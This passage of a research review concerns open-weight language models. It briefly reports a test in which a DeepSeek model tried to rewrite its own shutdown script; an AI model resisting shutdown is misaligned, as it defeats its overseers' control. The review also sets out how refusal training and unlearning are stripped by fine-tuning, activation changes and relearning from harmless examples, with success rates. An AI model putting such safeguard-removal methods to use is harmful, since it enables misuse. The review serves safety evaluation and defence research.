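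Both tests need a figure for W, which ordinary safety tests don't measure. A developer that reports how often its model refuses harmful requests has tested the version with safeguards, which a misuser wouldn't use. *Guardrails Under Test*, a study of terrorist misuse from CTC at West Point, covered 27 models, only two of them without safeguards. It asked each model each question only once, without retrying after a refusal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* lets researchers outside the companies measure the difference in a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite it as evidence that this difference grows as models get larger.

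### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The founding example is OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, before release. OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

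OpenAI asked whether this attacker could bring the model to what it calls High capability. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below High there.

First they trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Then they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't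 refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own on the fine-tuned model:

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
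| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments from unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The Gryphon test shows why evaluations should measure the fine-tuned model. The version OpenAI released scored zero because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, however, the fine-tuned model scored below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness.

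SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The study's main finding, that the altered model stayed below o3, therefore applies to OpenAI's own tests but not to SecureBio's.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking achieved very little. On professional-level puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program, its score rose by less than the margin of error, and it again scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early, and training on hacking didn't fix them.

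According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either domain. OpenAI also found that at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and it published the weights.

### How far the comparison with o3 goes

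OpenAI reasoned that o3 was below High, that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, and that gpt-oss was therefore below High. Outsiders can use published scores to check how the two models compare, but they can't check whether o3 was below High.

OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the experts in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, so the assessment depended heavily on that one test. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models that reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, asked for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't say what they were or how it had chosen them. The threshold for High can't have been far off, since OpenAI had begun treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only weeks earlier.

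METR's review was narrow. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and it considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. By its own count, OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval for what it published.

The comparison with other open-weight models is stronger evidence. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, to make it more dangerous, and compared it with rivals that nobody had fine-tuned this way. This exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what other open-weight models can already do, so a finding that it adds little is fairly reliable, at least for the abilities they tested.

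The figure for W is less certain, because the test measures only what the tested attacks achieved. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was small and patchy and the tools they gave the model were fairly simple. Better tools may later become available for the same weights. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, thinks much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and act on its own. The study also did not cover better-funded attackers. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the weights, which others could misuse.

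### Whether other developers have repeated the test

At least one developer has partly judged a release this way. Before publishing Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, Thinking Machines made fine-tuned versions of both that complied with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. These versions gave no new uplift and did about as well as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, one of them for these same dangers. Thinking Machines says a model whose dangerous abilities don't exceed those of existing models can still add risk by making those abilities easier to use, so it also considered how easy Inkling is to customise and its ability to handle images and sound.

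Thinking Machines' attack, as described, was milder than OpenAI's because it only removed the refusals, while OpenAI also trained its model in biology and hacking. That training matters most for judging removed knowledge, since a model that has only stopped refusing still lacks the knowledge its developer left out. Thinking Machines also published its conclusions without scores, so outsiders can't see how close the models came to the others.

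On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek set out a policy under which a model cleared for its own servers will need separate approval before the weights go public, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the filters that protect its online service. In a test by Concordia AI the week before, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those filters and 12% with them. But switching off the filters doesn't change the weights, as fine-tuning would, and news reports on the policy don't mention adversarial fine-tuning.

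### Lower thresholds and three zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 turns the worst-case approach into a general procedure. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They also argue that the threshold for dangerous ability should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can turn away some misusers and catch others, whereas an open release reaches all four kinds of actor at once.

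In the notation above, H should be lower for open weights, but Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower. They recommend an overall judgement that considers the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced actor could get it to do, and how well society could absorb the harm. For example, a model that is too dangerous to release now might be acceptable after DNA suppliers start screening orders. This approach makes sense, but it leaves a developer a lot of room to reach the answer it wants.

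The judgement puts a model in one of three zones:

- *Green:* the risk is broadly acceptable even from stripped or maliciously fine-tuned versions. The developer can publish the weights.
- *Yellow:* the risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and the hosting sites. The developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers access first.
- *Red:* the model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological threats. The framework takes these lines from an earlier one by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

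A closed model can stay in the yellow zone indefinitely, behind customer checks and filters, but a model intended for open release can stay there only until its weights are published. After that, it has to meet the green standard or its risk is uncontained. If a developer learns after publication that the model belongs in the red zone, the only responses the framework includes are ones by the rest of society.

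### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, the framework's example of a staged release, on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners access but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

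Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws in software, but the model's ability to exploit them grew even faster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking hardened software, up from 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would make cyber threats grow much faster.

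The two-week delay gave some defenders a head start. Z.AI says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and maintainers who hear of a flaw early can fix it before attackers have the same tool. But the delay didn't change the weights. Z.AI had also trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests, and it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would modify the model after release. Reports of the launch describe evaluations with partners and don't mention a test of a maliciously fine-tuned version. There is therefore less public evidence about the worst-case risks of GLM-5.3 than about those of gpt-oss, though GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking.

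### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

GLM-5.3 also shows how much the result of a marginal test depends on the baseline the developer chooses. On ExploitBench, it scored about 22 points higher than the open-weight Kimi K3, which scored 32.2%, but it added nothing over the closed model Claude Mythos 5, which scored 78.0%.

If closed models count as the baseline, hardly any open release will fail, because a developer could nearly always point to a better closed model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the most capable models in the institute's hacking tests have always been closed. Recent open-weight models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

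An open copy of a closed model's ability is still useful to an attacker, because nobody can ban its users and it may be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, and a comparison that treats closed models as already available to everyone ignores that time. Open-weight models are therefore the better baseline for judging a release, with closed models as a rough guide to what attackers can already get through jailbreaks.

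The main objection to marginal risk, that small increases add up, applies whichever baseline a developer uses, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If developers accept any increase below d, then after n releases the best available model can score up to

B₀ + n · d

where B₀ is the score at the start. With a limit of 5 points, ten releases could raise the score by almost 50 points, and every developer along the way could truthfully say that its own model added little. The developers need not be the same company, or even know of each other's plans. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem about their own method. They advise developers to look at absolute risk as well.

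DeepSeek's new policy has some of this weakness. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each kind of risk. A model at L1 is weaker than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after the applicable safety evaluations. A model at L2 matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones, and needs further analysis and an ethics committee's approval. A model at L3 matches the leading models, and DeepSeek will publish it only if the remaining risk is clearly below a fixed red line. Because the levels depend on what other models can do, an ability that puts a model at L3 today will put it at L1 once a stronger open-weight model exists, even though the ability will be no less useful to an attacker.

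Still, an absolute limit seems to achieve little if only one developer observes it. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere. Rising ability also needn't mean more harm if defences improve as fast. An absolute limit is useful earlier, when a developer is about to be the first to publish a dangerous model and can't justify the release by pointing to an existing open-weight model.

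### Fine-tuning on a company's servers

Some critics think the focus on open weights misses the real problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that companies also let customers fine-tune closed models over the internet. In an experiment Gomes cites, Qi and colleagues used this access to compromise the safety training of OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. The same attack worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Keeping weights private therefore prevents people from fine-tuning a downloaded copy, but not from fine-tuning the model through the company's own service. Gomes also expects restrictions to push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services, and would rather build controls into chips, which could record training runs.

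The experiment shows that closed models are vulnerable to fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning through a host is as risky as open weights. A host can monitor customers, inspect their training data, refuse a job and cut them off, and customers never get a copy of the model without safeguards to pass on. The host can also choose which models to offer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), in November 2025 Anthropic offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and OpenAI offered it for o4-mini and the GPT-4.1 family, when its leading model was GPT-5.

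These controls only help if the host uses them well, and a careful attacker may get past them. Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, accepts that the service allows worse misuse than ordinary access to a model, though it puts the risk below that of publishing the weights. So Gomes's argument is a good reason to run worst-case tests on hosted fine-tuning too, but it does little to justify dropping them for open-weight models, whose developers can't intervene later if the test missed something.

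### What removal can still contribute

This position is compatible with removing hazardous knowledge, which is one way to lower W. Suppose an ordinary model scores 70% on a test of hazardous knowledge, both before and after fine-tuning. A filtered version scores 30% as released and 62% after the same fine-tuning. Filtering lowers the score by 40 points at release, but under this position only the 8-point reduction that remains after fine-tuning counts in the decision to release.

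In OpenAI's study, the researchers detected no benefit from filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, which still left a large amount of biology text. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a filter matter, since other filters have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks.

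The study also didn't try the best test of the filter, which would have been to put the filtered documents back and continue pretraining. It lists this as a limitation and says that doing so might have raised the scores further. An attacker with a million dollars could probably afford the computing, given how little it costs to restore O'Brien and colleagues' much smaller filtered model, but might find the documents harder to get.

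How much removal helps depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. A good filter might considerably lower the worst case if the attacker has one computer and whatever texts they can find online, but it might hardly lower it if the attacker is a professional team with its own data. A developer that tests only against the weaker attacker will overestimate how much protection its filter provides.

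So far the developers who ran these tests could publish without relying on removal, because their models passed. Wallace and colleagues doubt that this will last. They write that if progress continues, even small open-weight models may reach High, and safe releases will probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks. A developer whose model fails the test can hold it back or try to make it less dangerous. DeepSeek's policy lists pausing the release and removing dangerous abilities among the options when the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). A developer that chooses removal then has to attack the new version as hard as the old one, and also try to retrain it in what was removed.

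## Whether refusal training and unlearning survive fine-tuning

Refusal training and unlearning both change a model that has already learned hazardous material. The main dispute is whether they erase that knowledge or only hide it. If they only hide it, an attacker may be able to recover it without hazardous texts.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives an exact definition of erasure. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, and a model that has read about it carries some trace of that in its weights. Now imagine a world where the answer was 1949, and suppose someone trains a model there and makes it unlearn the date in the same way. If unlearning really removes the fact, the two models' weights should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols:

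I(U(θ); Y) = 0

θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the right answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If the mutual information is zero, nobody could work out the answer from the weights, however much computing power they had. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, so the example uses two neighbouring years.

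### What each method trains the model to do

A common form of refusal training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each training example pairs a question with a preferred reply and a rejected one. For a hazardous question, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one is the correct answer, so training makes the refusal more probable relative to the answer.

Unlearning methods work on the model's activations or on its answers. The best-known method for hazardous knowledge is *RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning), which comes from the WMDP paper. Its forget term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random noise in some layers. When an unlearned model reads a question about a dangerous virus, its activations in those layers are close to noise, so it picks an answer more or less at random.

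Circuit breaking also changes the activations, but it trains the model until its activations on harmful text point at right angles to the original model's. The later layers then receive activations unlike those they previously turned into a harmful answer.

RMU and circuit breaking should therefore be harder to bypass than refusal training, because tricking the model out of a refusal shouldn't restore its normal activations. But their objectives, like that of refusal training, contain no term for what happens if somebody trains the model again.

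### The first relearning test

Li and colleagues had some evidence that unlearning changes a model more deeply than refusal training does. They tested CUT, an early form of their method that pushed a model's activations towards those of a novice instead of towards noise. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one question from each subject. The search jailbroke the ordinary version of Yi-34B, an open-weight model, in under 50 rounds. It produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 rounds, which took more than seven hours on one chip.

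CUT nonetheless failed the fine-tuning test in the same paper, in which an unlearned Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, regained its cybersecurity score. The paper doesn't settle whether the knowledge had survived unlearning or the model had learned it again, because it describes the fine-tuning texts in two incompatible ways. The main description says they were the harmless computing texts that the model was supposed to keep, while the caption to the results says they were the hazardous ones it was supposed to forget. If they were harmless, most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning, but if they were hazardous, the result shows only that a model can relearn what it is taught.

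### Recovery from harmless examples

Two groups working at the same time in 2024 designed tests to distinguish knowledge still hidden in a model from knowledge it relearns. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover much of the lost accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data largely unrelated to the removed knowledge. Neither kind of attack can teach the model the missing facts, so any knowledge recovered must already have been in the model.

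They applied three safeguards to Zephyr-7B, the open-weight model that Li and colleagues had used, and measured its accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The safeguards were RMU; negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes the model less likely to give particular answers; and refusal training by DPO, aimed at the same hazardous subjects.

| Safeguard | Biosecurity score before the attacks | After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | After altering activations, with weights unchanged | General knowledge (MMLU) before the attacks |
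|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% | 49.7% |

Before the attacks, refusal training had the lowest biosecurity score of the three methods. Łucki and colleagues counted whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer, so the score wasn't low simply because refusals counted as wrong. A near-random score on WMDP is therefore poor evidence of erasure, since a method that isn't designed to erase knowledge can produce one.

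RMU did the least damage to general knowledge and was also the easiest to undo. NPO was somewhat harder to undo but lowered the MMLU score by six points. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples instead of ten fully restored the hazardous knowledge under each of the three safeguards.

There are two reasons for caution about these figures. The harmless examples came from the material the model was supposed to keep, which included general biology, so they were somewhat related to the questions. Still, ten examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions about specialised virology. The method that altered activations used the original model for comparison. An attacker wouldn't normally have that model, though Łucki and colleagues devised a version of the method that doesn't need it.

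The experiment also weakens the earlier evidence from probes, because it shows that knowledge one method fails to find may still be in the model. Probing the RMU model's layers for answers gave at most 31.8% accuracy, close to guessing, yet other methods recovered nearly all the knowledge from the same weights.

### Facts the attacker never supplied

Deeb and Roger instead collected facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unconnected twentieth-century events, and made a model unlearn them. Then they divided the facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining would not improve the model's score on the fifth group, because knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't reveal the date of another.

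Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Besides lists of dates, Deeb and Roger used general exam questions and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They tested RMU and two other methods. One reverses ordinary training on the unwanted texts, making the model worse at predicting them, while training normally on the rest. The other teaches the model wrong answers.

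They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

and found a rate of at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other subjects.

That figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 70% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6%. Measured from the 25% expected from guessing, the attack still recovers about 81% of the knowledge.

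Retraining brought back most of the dates even when Deeb and Roger made the unlearning too strong to spare the model's other knowledge. They increased the strength of RMU on the dates until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, at which point the model was useless.

They also tried their test on a model they knew had hidden facts. They trained only the first half of its layers to teach it made-up birthdays, then only the second half to suppress them, which left the stored birthdays untouched. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

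The test can show that knowledge has survived, but a method might pass without removing the knowledge if it hid each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering some facts wouldn't uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### Why harmless training can undo a safeguard

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and other researchers reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the data were harmless and the user had no bad intentions. A company that adapts an open-weight model to answer customers' questions could therefore release a less safe model without noticing.

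The most likely explanation is that these safeguards rely on a small mechanism that all hazardous questions share. Łucki and colleagues traced RMU's effect on hazardous knowledge to about 0.9% of the model's weights, and refusal training's effect to 2.4%. Once RMU's mechanism detects a hazardous subject, it adds noise that persists through the rest of the model's processing. Disturbing the mechanism at any point can restore the answers to thousands of questions at once. Ordinary fine-tuning may disturb it simply because, unlike the developer's training, it rewards only predicting the new text and not keeping the safeguard.

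This fits Jain and colleagues' "wrapper" view that fine-tuning adds only a thin layer. If they are right, an attacker should be able to remove a safeguard quickly, without hazardous texts, and sometimes without any training. The 2024 experiments confirmed all three predictions.

The view also implies that knowledge a model learns during fine-tuning should be thin, and so easier to remove. Deeb and Roger found some support for this when they fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, not far from chance, but stayed high for the third, RMU. Unlearning researchers often take the shortcut of testing a method on fictional facts they have taught the model. This result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that a method that passes such a test may do much worse on what the model learned in pretraining.

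The thin-layer view is a hypothesis about the methods tried so far. It explains why methods with different objectives fail in similar ways, but it doesn't prove that training after pretraining can never erase anything. NPO's partial resistance suggests that the layer's thickness can vary.

### Training against simulated attackers

One answer to these failures is to put the attacker into the training objective. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each round of training they simulate several fine-tuning attacks on it, look at the models that result, and adjust the starting weights so that the next attacks will fare worse. The training minimises

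λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, E is the average over the attacks, and L_TR is small when the attacked model is still safe. L_retain is small when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to where they were. The two λ factors set the balance between safety and usefulness.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues' earlier method tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa's team used that objective on a large language model, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but stayed low after that, so an attacker only had to keep training. TAR instead aims to maximize the attacked model's uncertainty about hazardous text, so that every next token is about equally likely. With this objective, the simulated attacks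 eventually failed at every step.

The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The simulated attacks in training had lasted only 64 steps. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions before the attacks, average accuracy on them afterwards, and accuracy on the rest of MMLU.

| Subject removed | WMDP score with no safeguard | RMU, before → after | TAR, before → after | Other knowledge, no safeguard → TAR |
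|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

By these figures, TAR was far better than any earlier method, but it lowered the model's scores on other knowledge by an average of 10.6 points.

The results varied widely between attacks, though. In biosecurity, most of the attacks left TAR's score close to 25%, but six of the 26 raised it to 52% or more, including one that raised it to 68%, almost the level of the unprotected model. An attacker who can try all 26 can use the most successful one, so the best result matters more than the average. TAR did better by this measure in the other two subjects, where no attack raised the score above 38%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is weaker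 against some kinds of fine-tuning that differ from those simulated in training. They think later work could easily fix this, and they show that a developer can patch a particular weakness once it is known.

TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded on average 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary refusal-trained model. Circuit breaking did worst, at 84.8%, even though it had been good at resisting jailbreaks before the attacks. So a safeguard that lets few jailbreak prompts through can still give no protection against fine-tuning.

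### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper, from 2024, claimed resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, with tests of up to 5,000 steps and 28 attacks. A revised preprint by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 claim resistance to only hundreds of steps, and both describe up to 26 attacks.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, independently tested the larger claim by running TAR's own attacks on the model its developers had published. They used the original code and ran each attack five times, with a different random seed each time. Some runs defeated the safeguard. Results could also change greatly with slightly different training settings, another implementation of the same training procedure, or a small change in how the test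 presented its questions.

Qi and colleagues found the same problem with representation noising, or RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise in every layer. The original experiments always fed the attacker's training examples to the model in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 in two of the settings they tried. The published results were accurate, since they fell within the range of the new ones, but an attacker could get past the defence by running the same attack a few more times.

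*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, had already reported some of these problems. An appendix describes a stronger attack that defeats the method and results that depend heavily on the random numbers used in a run. The main results left both out, so anyone who read only those would have overestimated the defence, which is the sort of mistake Qi and colleagues were warning about.

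Qi and colleagues object to broad claims about these defences, not to the aim of building them. One of them, Peter Henderson, had proposed self-destructing models in 2022, and he and two others in the group had also worked on Łucki's study. The group credits both defences as early progress and accepts that such methods may still make attacks harder. As a model for better claims, they cite the rating system for safes. A TL-15 label means that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools, so a buyer knows roughly how much protection it offers. By that standard, "tamper-resistant" is too vague, and a useful claim would state which attacks a model resists and for how long, such as 500 steps.

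### Newer defences and outside tests

According to Casper and colleagues, the usual refusal and unlearning methods fail within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while the best defences last several hundred steps in outside tests. Defences that last longer tend to make the model noticeably less knowledgeable or less fluent. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit its developers used to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, takes its figure of several hundred steps from Casper and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm that figure.

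*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026), the largest outside test of newer methods, examined what happens if an attacker continues fine-tuning. It reviewed fifteen defences, twelve published since 2025, and grouped them by their intended effect on the attacker. *Anchoring* defences, such as TAR and RepNoise, are meant to stop harmful training from making progress. *Self-destruction* defences allow progress but are meant to make the model's general abilities collapse along the way. One of these, SEAM, arranges the weights so that a training step that makes the model better at harmful text makes it worse at everything else.

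Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen defences share the weakness of assuming a limited attacker. Some protect the model only against small changes to its weights or activations. Others scramble the harmful activations that exist at release, simulate a short attack, or tie harmful abilities to useful ones. Once the weights are public, nothing maintains these protections, and enough training can push the model outside the conditions its developer prepared for. Simulating longer attacks doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can see the finished model before choosing how long to train.

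To test this, they built six of the defences into four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each at three speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run went through the same harmful examples three times. They didn't tailor the attack to any of the defences. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, at the fastest speed, all six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

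The count of 72 out of 72 includes any increase in harmfulness, however small, so the defences did less badly than it suggests. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout for Zephyr-7B, but not for the other three models. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. That loss is a partial success for the defence, and a serious obstacle to misuse that takes real skill.

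The study also measured how willing models were to answer harmful requests, not whether they recovered specialised knowledge, and it left out RMU and TAR. One of the six defences began as a method for unlearning hazardous biology, but the researchers adapted it to suppress harmful replies in general. The results are therefore more informative about refusals than about unlearning, for which the best evidence is still from 2024 and early 2025.

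Tests that stop at a fixed number of steps tend to miss this kind of slow failure. *TamperTest*, another recent set of tools, instead measures safety and general ability throughout an attack and combines the results into one score, which should make it harder to report only the point at which a defence performs best. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that even attacks that involve no training got past defences built to survive fine-tuning, raising attack success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

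### Whether hiding could be enough

Deeb and Roger accept in principle that hazardous knowledge could safely stay in a model's weights if it were hard enough to reach. But they point out that researchers have repeatedly overestimated how hard hidden knowledge is to reach, whereas a model that doesn't contain the knowledge can't reveal it under any attack.

The reply is stronger for accidental removal of safeguards than for deliberate removal. Qi and colleagues distinguish between safety in the average case, where an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident, and security in the worst case, where someone is trying to remove it. A defence that lasts for a few hundred training steps could prevent many accidents, but it is much less use against someone who is determined to remove it and can rerun the training overnight.

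Casper and colleagues still see room for improvement. TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow range of attacks, so training against a wider range might help, as might training for much longer or during pretraining. Developers could also study how models that are truly ignorant of a subject differ internally, and try to reproduce those differences. But Casper and colleagues also raise the possibility that methods applied after pretraining are fundamentally limited and may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

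Unlearning traditionally aims to produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data. No independently tested method comes close. Filtering that data out before training produces such a model directly, which may be why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning so much better.

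## Whether language models trained on filtered data stay ignorant

Developers filter training data so that a model will have little hazardous knowledge on release and still have little after someone fine-tunes it. Researchers have tested both outcomes in language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their filtered models start with much less hazardous knowledge than ordinary models, though not always none, and learn it more slowly during fine-tuning than models whose safeguards were added after training. The difference in speed varies widely between experiments, and one group doubts that the initial lack of knowledge explains it.

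### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

The strongest evidence for removal is still *Deep Ignorance*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026 by O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on another 50 billion in a final stage with more academic papers and practice questions. One model trained on unfiltered data, and the others trained only on data that passed a filter.

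The two-stage filter screens for the kind of biology that WMDP tests. For the first stage, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers that WMDP's makers had labelled as relevant. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its uses, which left 6,178 terms. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small language model trained to recognise the labelled papers, which kept some documents and discarded others. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training, because looking up words takes very little computing and the second stage processes only the documents flagged by the first.

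On its own, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test on mixed documents, but most of what it flagged was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing harmless text to letting hazardous text in, so in the main stage of training they discarded everything the list flagged. Their "strong" filter does the same in the final stage of training. Their "weak" filter uses a second filtering step in that stage to keep harmless documents that the list flagged, which nearly halves the number removed.

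### What the filtered models knew

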